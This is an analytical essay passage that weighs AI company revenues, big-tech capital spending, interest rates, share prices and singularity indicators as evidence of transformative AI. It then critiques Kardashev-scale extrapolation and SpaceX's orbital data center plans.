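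A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, so one good month can raise the figure a lot. Quarterly revenue under standard accounting rules is steadier. Anthropic's was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculates that quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Over a year, the earlier rate would increase revenue 35-fold and the later one less than fivefold.

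A forecast for 2029 therefore depends mostly on which months the forecaster uses to measure growth. From July to October, the run rate grew at a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year. If that continued, Anthropic's revenue would be around $680 billion in March 2029 instead of $9 trillion. The filing warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

But cautious forecasts look wrong too. The critic cited a leaked internal projection of about $150 billion in revenue for 2029. Even at the slower pace since July, Anthropic's run rate would pass that in mid-2027.

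OpenAI's revenue growth slowed more abruptly. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts the run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Customers disliked GPT-6.2, and rivals had good models. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its revenue run rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

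Two flat months are too few to show that demand for AI has stopped growing, especially since some customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google. One company's revenue is also weak evidence of what AI as a whole can do. Revenue differs from usage, because prices change. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so use of its models grew faster than its sales.

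### When a high level of revenue would be evidence

The defender in the forum debate, who would count AI revenue of $1–3 trillion a year as evidence of AGI, started from the roughly $35 trillion the world spends on knowledge work each year. If AI is worth six times what customers pay for it, replacing all of that work would correspond to about $6 trillion in annual revenue, and even part of that revenue would mean a great change. The spending figure and the multiple of six both came from an AI's estimates. If AI were worth only twice its price, replacing the same work would correspond to more than $17 trillion in revenue.

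Anthropic and OpenAI together now take in about $130 billion a year, or 0.12% of world product. The sum is rough because the companies calculate their run rates differently. If both grew 2.4-fold a year, their combined revenue would reach $1 trillion in early 2029, but OpenAI is currently growing much more slowly than that.

I think the defender is largely right about what such revenue would mean, but a trillion dollars is only about 1% of the world economy, and a very useful tool for programmers, advertisers and call centers could plausibly earn that without being able to do most human work. The argument gets much stronger at $10 trillion. But nobody can use that future revenue as evidence today. Whether we should expect the revenue curve to continue depends partly on whether we expect AGI, so extending the curve can't settle whether AGI is coming.

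Investors are not betting on the full extrapolation. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November 2026, and they closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 they were trading 45% above the sale price, valuing it at about $2.2 trillion. Investors who expected $9 trillion in revenue in 2029 would pay over $5 trillion for the company now, even if they valued it at only one year's revenue and demanded a 25% annual return.

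We can also work backward from the price. Suppose investors want a 15% annual return and expect the company to be worth five times its revenue in 2031. Revenue would have to reach about $870 billion, eleven times the October figure. That would be extraordinary growth for a company of this size, but it could happen in an economy like today's.

### What investment implies about productivity

Companies' investments show what their managers expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and ask how productive AI must have become to justify it.

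| Year | Capital expenditure of the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | about 0.5% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages are approximate because the spending is worldwide. Spending in the telecommunications boom peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

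In their model, the AI sector produces output Y from capital K and productivity z:

Y = z^(1−α)K^α, with α = 1/3.

Each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. A firm keeps investing until the last unit earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require:

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ.

Here r, the required return, is 15% a year, and δ, the share of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, is 25%. If r and δ stay the same, z/K must also stay the same, so a firm that wants 2.7 times as much capital must believe productivity has become 2.7 times as high.

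To find that number, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. The stock of capital, K₀, was then 155/0.25, or $620 billion. If productivity jumps by a factor of m just before 2024, and firms adjust at once, their total investment over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is

K₀[δ + (m − 1) + 3δm].

The first term is the cost of replacing old equipment in the first year, the second is the cost of enlarging the stock, and the third is the cost of maintaining the larger stock for three more years. Actual and planned spending totals $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7.

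Nearly half of that total is spending in 2027, for which no company has issued guidance. If the firms only repeated their 2026 spending in 2027, m would be 2.4, and if they fell back to the 2025 level, it would be 2.0. The simplification about timing, however, makes m too low, because most of the spending comes late and less of the equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027 than it assumes. If we follow the stock year by year, it reaches about $2.2 trillion, or 3.5 times its old size.

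### From the boom to the growth scenarios

A 2.7-fold gain in one small sector raises GDP by only about 5%. The paper's larger figures come from possible further booms of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
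| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they cite the wide disagreement among AI forecasters. If we weight the scenarios by their probabilities, AI adds about 26% to GDP by 2030, and four-fifths of that comes from the assumed booms.

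The names also exaggerate the growth in the scenarios. Even the one called singularity would fall well short of what Davidson calls "explosive growth", which is more than 30% a year. An extra 58% over seven years is less than 7% a year, while growth of 30% a year would make the economy over six times as large in the same period.

### How much rests on rational investors

The formula infers a productivity boom from any surge in investment. It would have inferred one from the fiber-optic cables laid in the late 1990s, many of which went unused for years after their owners went bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter say that their method finds the boom managers *believe* has happened, and that the managers could be collectively wrong.

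They also discuss how companies could invest too much without anyone misjudging the technology. If a market will have only one or two winners, each company may spend as if it will be one of them, so all five can make a sensible bet and still build far more than the market needs. To test how much this matters, they calculate m separately for each firm as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The result ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

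They conclude that the implied jump is large even when each firm is considered separately. This shows that each company has to be optimistic, but it doesn't answer the objection, because all five may be counting on the same customers. If each company expects to win a market that only one can win, adding up their investments overstates what AI is worth.

Managers can also invest too little, either from caution or to protect their prices by keeping capacity scarce, in which case the true boom would be larger than 2.7. Nobody knows how these errors balance. The investment figures are good evidence that well-informed people, who can see their own order books, expect AI to earn several times what it did in 2022. They are much weaker evidence of how much AI will have raised economic output by 2030.

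### Interest rates as a forecast

Share prices and capital spending depend on which companies win. Interest rates don't, which makes them a cleaner test in principle. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. A simple version of the relation is

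r = ρ + γg + x,

where ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and x is the yearly risk of extinction. If γ is 1, growth of 30% a year would push the real rate above 30%.

Investors aren't certain of anything like that, but even a chance of transformative AI should raise interest rates. Suppose an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to bondholders if AI makes them enormously rich or kills them. If the chance of either outcome by the time a bond repays in T years is p, the bond loses a fraction p of its value, and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

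| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield | Rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are upper limits, since someone who has become five times richer still has some use for another dollar. A modest chance within 30 years would be hard to detect. Thirty-year real yields on US government bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to 2.7% in May 2026, but much of the increase came before ChatGPT was released, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

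However, a high chance within ten years should be visible in ten-year real yields. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, but ten-year real yields in mid-2026 were high but within their historical range. Either bond investors disagree with that forecast, or they expect such an AI to change consumption far less than the forecasters do. Probably few bond investors have studied the question, and one who has can't easily move a market this large alone.

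Wachter and Wachter give two reasons why the signal may be weaker than this. People who are uncertain about the future save more as a precaution, which holds rates down. They calculate that if people are moderately averse to risk, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even when AI has become nearly the whole economy. Faster growth would also make government debt safer. If growth were two percentage points higher for 30 years, US debt would fall from about 120% of GDP to 65%, and the lower risk of default could reduce the yield by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

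*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of growth or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, had become less likely.

That is the opposite of what we would expect if each new model convinced investors that transformative AI was near. But the test measures how each release compared with investors' expectations, so a model that fell short of them could lower yields even while investors thought AI was advancing quickly. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic news in the weeks after each one could have affected yields. The study can't show how investors reacted to the faster progress of 2026.

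### Why share prices might miss transformative AI

A share is worth the dividends its owner will receive, discounted because they arrive later. If dividends D grow at a constant rate g and investors require a return of r, the price is

P = D/(r − g).

A share that pays $2 is worth $50 if r is 7% and g is 3%. If expected growth rises to 6% and nothing else changes, the price jumps to $200. But expecting faster growth also raises interest rates, for the reasons Chow and colleagues give. If r rises to 10%, the share is still worth $50, and a forecaster who watches the price will miss the rise in expected growth.

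In the part of their paper on interest rates, Wachter and Wachter use assumptions under which this cancellation is exact, so the market is worth 49.5 times yearly consumption whether or not a boom is likely. But elsewhere they infer the long-run chance of a boom from share prices. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies were paying dividends of 1.06% of their share price. If investors require a return of about 8% after inflation, the remaining 7% has to come from growth, which in the model means a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold boom.

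This works only if the required return stays constant. It also depends on the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of bonds, which Wachter and Wachter assume is 5 percentage points. If investors now demand only 3 points, the implied chance of a boom drops below 3% a year. High share prices may show that investors expect fast growth, or just that they have become less afraid of shares.

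It is also uncertain who would own the gains from transformative AI. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November 2026, OpenAI still has none, and the company that profits most may not exist yet. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers through lower prices. Governments could tax the gains or take over the companies. AI could also ruin many firms in today's stock indexes, so a broad index might rise little even if a few AI companies became immensely valuable.

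The risk of catastrophe also limits what a share is worth now, because shareholders will never collect the dividends if AI kills or disempowers them. An investor who thinks this as likely as great abundance has reason to spend money now instead of investing it. For all these reasons, flat share prices would be weak evidence against transformative AI. High prices are weak evidence for it, since a profitable AI product that changes much less would also produce them.

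### What a bubble would look like

In a bubble, investors pay prices that the eventual profits can't justify. While it lasts, the charts look much the same as in a sound boom, with spending, suppliers' profits and share prices all rising. The two differ in what the new equipment earns from people outside the boom.

On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, each dollar of AI equipment must bring in 40 cents a year, 25 to cover wear and 15 for investors. If the five firms add about $1.5 trillion of equipment by the end of 2027, it has to earn a little over $600 billion a year after running costs. Anthropic and OpenAI now collect about $130 billion before costs, and only part of that goes to the five firms. The five firms also have other customers and their own uses for the equipment. Amazon's annualized cloud revenue alone rose by about $50 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Most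 of the equipment also isn't running yet. The gap therefore doesn't prove that there is a bubble, but revenue has to keep growing very quickly to close it.

Revenue is also harder to interpret when companies invest in their own customers. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of what they invest comes back to them as sales. Ehsan notes that Amazon's profit in the second quarter included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, so a higher valuation for one AI company appears as profit at another. Investors who cite those profits to justify higher share prices are partly using their own optimism as evidence.

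Future orders depend on the same few companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, almost all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages about $108 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue run rate of $81 billion, so its suppliers are relying on its growth to continue.

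AI shares fell in October on news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). When word of two months of flat sales came out on December 4, Nvidia fell by 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, by 12%, although a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before also contributed. Investors who bought these shares because they expected a transformed economy in the 2030s would have little reason to care about two months of sales, so the falls look more like worry about whether customers will pay for the data centers now under construction.

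A crash could delay transformative AI by cutting off the money for larger training runs and experiments. But it would not show that transformative AI is impossible, just as the crash of 2000 did not show that the internet was useless.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking past prices to the economy itself. In 2021 he asked whether growth was approaching an "economic singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI make it accelerate sharply. He listed six signs:

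- capital can easily replace labor
- productivity growth is rising
- a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital
- the amount of capital is rising relative to output
- information technology makes up a rising share of capital
- more of the growth in productivity is missing from official statistics

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates his analysis every month. The lab kept his signs about productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology. It dropped two others because they are hard to measure, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it could rise or fall as a singularity approached. The ratio may rise while firms buy machines that don't yet produce much, as now, but it could fall in a fully automated economy if each machine produced more and more.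 The lab also added other series, including interest rates, energy use, and the share of a product's price that pays for capital across its whole supply chain.

On July 1, 2026, two of the tracker's 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence.

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
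| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software compared with research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total productivity growth; output per hour worked; capital's share along supply chains (two measures); total energy use |

The two strong readings are less impressive than they sound, because a series that was already climbing before modern AI can score "strong" simply by continuing to climb. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulates what would have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. In its notes, the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

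The rule would also give each indicator a 20% chance of at least a mild reading if nothing had changed, so about two or three of the 12 would show one by chance. Six did, but several of the series overlap, and most of the readings reflect the construction boom, in which the United States is buying more computers and generating somewhat more electricity to run them.

Construction adds to GDP as soon as it happens, even if no one ever uses the building. According to Wachter and Wachter, AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the American economy's 2.2% growth in the year to the end of 2025. Productivity is a better test, because it should rise only if companies get more out of their workers and machines. In the July readings, neither output per hour nor total productivity growth departed from recent levels.

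## Extending the curve to the energy of a star: the Kardashev scale

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by whether they use the power of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised it in 1964 for people searching for alien radio signals. Some advocates of rapid AI development now use it to describe where they think technology is heading. In 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which acquired his AI company xAI that February, cited the scale in a license application and again in a prospectus for investors. Extending the growth of humanity's energy use to Type II would mean multiplying it by about 19 trillion, to the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts that the Sun gives off.

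### What Kardashev calculated

Kardashev's paper, "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", is five pages long, and most of it calculates how strong a signal would have to be for 1960s radio telescopes to detect it. According to the Space.com article *The Kardashev scale*, that strength is also the threshold for Type II. In *What Kardashev Really Said*, Nielsen (2014) quotes the original definitions and complains that few people who use the scale have read them.

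| Type | Kardashev's description | Power in watts | Years away in 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Close to the Earth's level at the time | 4 × 10¹² | about 0 |
| II | Able to use the energy its star radiates | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3,200 |
| III | Has energy on the scale of its galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5,800 |

In this scheme, Type I civilizations like ours listen for signals sent by Types II and III. Ćirković (2016) still rates the scale among the best legacies of the early search for alien intelligence, because it sorts possible targets by their effect on their physical surroundings.

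The dates in the last column come from a simple trend line. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) reports that Kardashev assumed energy use would grow by 1% a year, which he considered cautious. If power has to rise by a factor of R and grows by a fraction g each year, the wait is

years = ln R / ln(1 + g).

For Type II, R is 10¹⁴, which gives about 3,240 years. For Type III it is 10²⁵, which gives about 5,790.

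The date for Type III can't be right as a forecast. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody leaving the Earth could reach most of its stars within 5,800 years. Even if a civilization spread at the speed of light, the number of stars it reached would grow at most with the cube of time, and its percentage growth would fall every year. Kardashev described his estimates as "unquestionably of no more than a tentative nature", and his case for searching for signals from other civilizations didn't depend on when humanity would reach each type.

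### Sagan's formula and the timetable

The astronomer Carl Sagan found the steps too coarse, since each type used about ten billion times as much power as the one before. He added decimals. In its usual form, his index is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Type I is then 10¹⁶ watts, Type II 10²⁶ and Type III 10³⁶. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the logarithm of that is 13.3, so K is 0.73.

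Humanity's rating of about 0.73 on Sagan's index corresponds to only 0.2% of the power needed for Type I, because the index is logarithmic. Sagan's Type I also requires 2,500 times as much power as Kardashev's. Humanity is centuries away from it, although it passed Kardashev's threshold decades ago. Kardashev's 1964 figure for the Earth comes to 0.66 on Sagan's index, and the fivefold growth in power since then has added only 0.07.

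| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to Type I (10¹⁶ watts) | Years to Type II (10²⁶ watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620 | 2,940 |
| 2% | 310 | 1,480 |
| 3% | 210 | 990 |

Past growth in energy use has been within this range. *2060* (2022) puts the average at 2.43% a year from 1965 to 2020, but growth was about 5% in the late 1960s and has been between 1% and 2% in most years since 2010. *Kardashev's Conundrum* tests constant exponential growth against six decades of data and rejects it. The paper also notes that no survey of the sky has confirmed a Type II civilization.

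The statistical result holds for the past, but sixty years of slowing growth can't show that Type II is out of reach. Growth can also pick up again. American electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, while the economy grew by about a third, but it has since grown faster, partly because of data centers. The lack of any sign of other civilizations is weak evidence too, because intelligent life may be rare.

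### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. Hotter objects radiate more, in proportion to the fourth power of their absolute temperature. If the greenhouse effect stays the same, the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins is roughly

T = 288 × (1 + P/A)^(1/4),

where P is the heat people add and A is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

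| Human power use | Years away at 2% growth | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ watts (now) | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 10¹⁵ watts | 200 | 0.6 °C |
| 10¹⁶ watts (Type I) | 310 | 6 °C |
| 10¹⁷ watts | 430 | 47 °C |

Waste heat would warm the Earth separately from carbon dioxide, and feedbacks such as extra water vapor would add to the warming. The physicist Tom Murphy popularized the calculation. He assumed that energy use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, and found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that growth of around 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth.

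Solar panels on the ground only partly avoid the limit. They mostly use sunlight that would have heated the ground anyway, although a dark panel absorbs more of it than pale sand does. The supply of sunlight is also fixed, and after about 440 years of 2% annual growth, human energy use would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

Energy use can therefore keep growing exponentially for more than a few centuries only if most of it moves off the Earth. But this limit is no reason to put data centers in orbit now. A terawatt of data centers on the ground, ten times what SpaceX hopes to launch each year, would directly warm the planet by less than a thousandth of a degree.

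### From a search tool to a goal

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members want AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start it in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He and his co-founders argue from thermodynamics that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organize itself in ways that capture and use more of it, and that this tendency produced life, markets and intelligence. They want civilization to follow it, and they measure success by progress up the Kardashev scale. AI matters to them because it would use a great deal of energy and help people find more.

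The investor Marc Andreessen, who listed Verdon's pseudonym among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), proposed raising everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiplying the total by 1,000. That comes to about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts. Using that much energy would warm the Earth by nearly 40 °C unless it came from sunlight already reaching the ground.

The thermodynamic idea that driven matter organizes itself to absorb more energy comes from work on small physical systems, and it gives no growth rate for an economy. It also can't show that using more energy is good. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a forest does, but that doesn't make the fire better. *Kardashev's Conundrum* makes a related objection, that a wasteful civilization gets the same rating on the Kardashev scale as one that uses the same power for sophisticated computing.

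### SpaceX's "first step"

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted to meet "the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI". SpaceX called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" in its application. Five days later, the FCC asked for public comments in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which quotes that phrase and cites Kardashev's 1964 paper in a footnote.

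Musk gave what he called the "basic math" on February 2, according to MeriTalk. If SpaceX launched a million tons of satellites a year and each ton supported 100 kilowatts of computing, it would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. According to Space Connect, the filing described possible hourly flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, each carrying 200 tonnes, and a long-term path to adding a terawatt a year.

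The claim then reached investors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus dated June 1, includes "Kardashev Type II" in its glossary and describes the company's work as "ultimately propelling us to Kardashev Type II status". But it warns that orbital computing relies on technology that is unproven or doesn't exist and "may not achieve commercial viability". It also says that the timeline for launching 100 gigawatts a year may be "difficult or impossible to determine", and it gives no dated forecast for anything beyond the company's first satellites, which SpaceX expects to launch in 2028 at the earliest. Securities law encourages companies to list everything that could go wrong, so these warnings don't mean that SpaceX expects to fail.

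The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) describes it as the first American authorization for a network designed to process data in orbit. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, which would have required half the satellites within six years and the rest within nine. Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the FCC instead required one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all by November 2040.

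A license allows SpaceX to build the system but is no evidence that it can. If the company launched its first satellite only at the 2033 deadline, it would have to go from one to a million in seven years. That is 20 doublings, or one every four months. From 2038 to 2040 it would have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day. After seven years of launches, it has about 10,000 Starlink internet satellites.

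### How far 100 gigawatts is from the Sun

A hundred gigawatts of new computing would use about a fifth as much electricity as the United States does on average, and a hundred times as much as one of the largest AI campuses of 2026. Adding it to humanity's total power use would raise K on the Kardashev scale only from 0.7301 to 0.7303, as much as three months of ordinary growth at 2% a year.

| Target | Watts | Doublings from 100 gigawatts | Years at 100 gigawatts a year |
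|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present use | 2 × 10¹³ | 8 | 200 |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 17 | 100,000 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 32 | 3.8 billion |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 52 | 3.8 million billion |

The last column shows that SpaceX's plan gives linear growth, not exponential growth, because it adds the same amount every year. Even that growth stops once old satellites need replacing. If each satellite lasts five years, a fleet built by launching 100 gigawatts a year stops growing at 500 gigawatts. Exponential growth would require the launch rate itself to keep doubling.

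The orbits also limit how much power SpaceX could collect. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the highest approved altitude as 1,002 kilometers. A shell of solar panels around the whole Earth at that height would intercept about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, less than a billionth of what the Sun emits. To capture much more, a civilization has to put its collectors in orbit around the Sun. "First step" can reasonably mean, at most, that SpaceX could learn how to build those collectors from its satellites near the Earth.

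Business Today's *'Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power'* (2026) reports Musk's claim in June that even this smaller target could power AI far smarter than humanity. The arithmetic supports the claim if energy is the only constraint. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use 160 gigawatts. A millionth of the Sun's output is over two billion times that.

A millionth of the Sun's output is 19 million times humanity's present energy use, and would take about 850 years to reach at 2% annual growth. Collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need an area 550 times the surface of the Earth. At 100 kilowatts a ton, the equipment would weigh about 4 × 10¹⁵ tons. That is about one part in 19,000 of the Moon's mass, but far too much to launch from the Earth. SpaceX therefore talks about factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher to send their products into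 space. It says that a lunar base would allow AI computing to grow by terawatts a year. At one terawatt a year, reaching a millionth of the Sun's output would take 380 million years.

The comparison with brains also counts against using the Kardashev scale to forecast AI. If machines became as efficient as brains, 160 gigawatts would be enough to match all human thinking, and humanity's K would stay at about 0.73. Transformative AI could therefore arrive without visibly changing K, and a civilization could also reach Type I without transformative AI.

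### Launch, cooling and cost

By March 2026, SpaceX had put a total of about 7,400 tonnes into orbit. Launching a million tonnes a year would mean lifting 135 times that total every year. The current version of Starship is supposed to carry 100 tonnes, so SpaceX would need 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. If it doubles the payload as planned, it would need half as many. Starship was still making test flights in November 2026.

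The prospectus allows a rough check of the cost. It gives the historical average price of reaching orbit as $18,500 per kilogram, and the price on the first Falcon 9 rocket in 2010 as $2,700 per kilogram. Its goal is to cut the historical price by at least 99%, to $185 or less. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt of capacity would weigh 10,000 tonnes.

| Price per kilogram | Cost of launching one gigawatt |
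|---|---|
| $18,500 (historical average) | $185 billion |
| $2,700 (Falcon 9, 2010) | $27 billion |
| $185 (SpaceX's goal) | $1.9 billion |

A one-gigawatt campus on the ground costs about $50 billion, mostly for chips that an orbital campus would also need. Launching the orbital campus at the 2010 price would add more than half that amount. At SpaceX's goal price, launch would cost less than the satellites, which would add $10 billion if they cost $1,000 per kilogram to build, excluding the chips.

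Supporters disagree about when orbital data centers will become competitive on cost. In January 2026, SpaceX estimated that orbit could become the cheapest place for large AI workloads within two to three years, according to Space Connect. Google researchers, whose company has its own orbital project called Suncatcher, estimated in 2025 that launch prices might fall below $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s. Launching a data center would then cost about as much as the electricity for one on the ground. Google's date is more plausible, since SpaceX doesn't expect to launch its first AI satellites before 2028.

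Cheap energy is a weak argument for moving AI computing to orbit, because electricity is a small part of the cost. SpaceX says that solar arrays in space can collect over five times as much energy per unit of area as those on the ground, which is about right, because orbit has no clouds and hardly any night if the satellite follows the right path. But according to the prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips on the ground. Those chips need around 0.8 gigawatts of power, and at six cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity costs a little over $400 million a year. Free electricity would therefore reduce Anthropic's bill by about 3%. Computing capacity might be added faster in orbit, though, if power shortages and local opposition keep holding up construction on the ground.

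Not all the satellites would have constant sunlight either. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a representative layout in which half of the satellites orbit near the line between day and night, where the Sun almost always shines. The other half are in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator and would spend roughly a third of their time in the Earth's shadow, so they would need batteries or would have to shut down for part of each orbit.

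A satellite can cool its chips by radiating heat, though many people assume that cooling makes the idea impossible because a vacuum carries no heat away. A flat panel at 60 °C radiates about 1,250 watts per square meter, counting both sides, so 100 kilowatts of chips would need a radiator of at least 80 square meters. The satellite's solar array would be almost four times as large.

The difficulty is weight, because kilowatts per tonne measures the whole satellite, which Converge Digest explains includes solar arrays, radiators, chips and structure. Even a light radiator, at 5 kilograms per square meter, would take up 400 of the 1,000 kilograms that Musk's figure allows for 100 kilowatts. One of Nvidia's standard AI racks on the ground weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, which is less than 100 kilowatts a tonne even without solar panels or a radiator. Engineers could strip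 a lot of metal out of such a rack, but the target is still very demanding. If they managed only 50 kilowatts a tonne, every launch figure above would double.

The loudest critics of the plan compete with SpaceX. A reader's comment on IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* (2026) quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as calling it "far from reality". Amazon, which has its own satellite network, also asked the FCC to reject the application. SpaceX replied that Amazon was contradicting itself by calling the system both unlikely to be built and a threat to competition. It also calculated that a million satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers.

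The risk of collisions depends on how the satellites move, so that percentage is a poor guide to it. In the representative layout, some rings hold over 11,000 satellites, spaced about four kilometers apart, and Szondy gives their size as 70 to 75 meters. They would all travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed, which lowers the risk, but one that lost control would have many others nearby.

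Disposal may be a harder problem. If the satellites weigh a tonne each and last five years, 200,000 tonnes of satellite would burn up in the atmosphere every year, several times the mass of natural meteoroids. SpaceX has promised to deploy the system in phases and monitor the effects.

### A scale without a mechanism

Engineers could explain why transistors would shrink again, as Moore's Law predicted, and what might stop them. The Kardashev scale only defines levels of power and includes no mechanism for moving a civilization from one to the next. The growth rate therefore has to come from somewhere else, and the time needed to reach a star's output depends almost entirely on that rate. Growing from 100 gigawatts to roughly the Sun's output takes 52 doublings, or 52 years at one doubling a year, 520 years at one a decade, and about 1,800 years at 2% annual growth.

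Advocates of a fast timetable do have a possible mechanism. If robots on the Moon or Mercury built solar collectors and used the energy to run more mines and factories, growth would be exponential until the raw material ran out. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg analyzed such a case in their 2013 paper *Eternity in Six Hours* and found that the machines could take Mercury apart in about 30 years. This is physically possible, but nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw rock, even on Earth, so there are no data from which to estimate a doubling time. AI that could design and run such factories would make this far more likely, but the rise in energy use would then be a result of the AI and couldn't be used as evidence for it.

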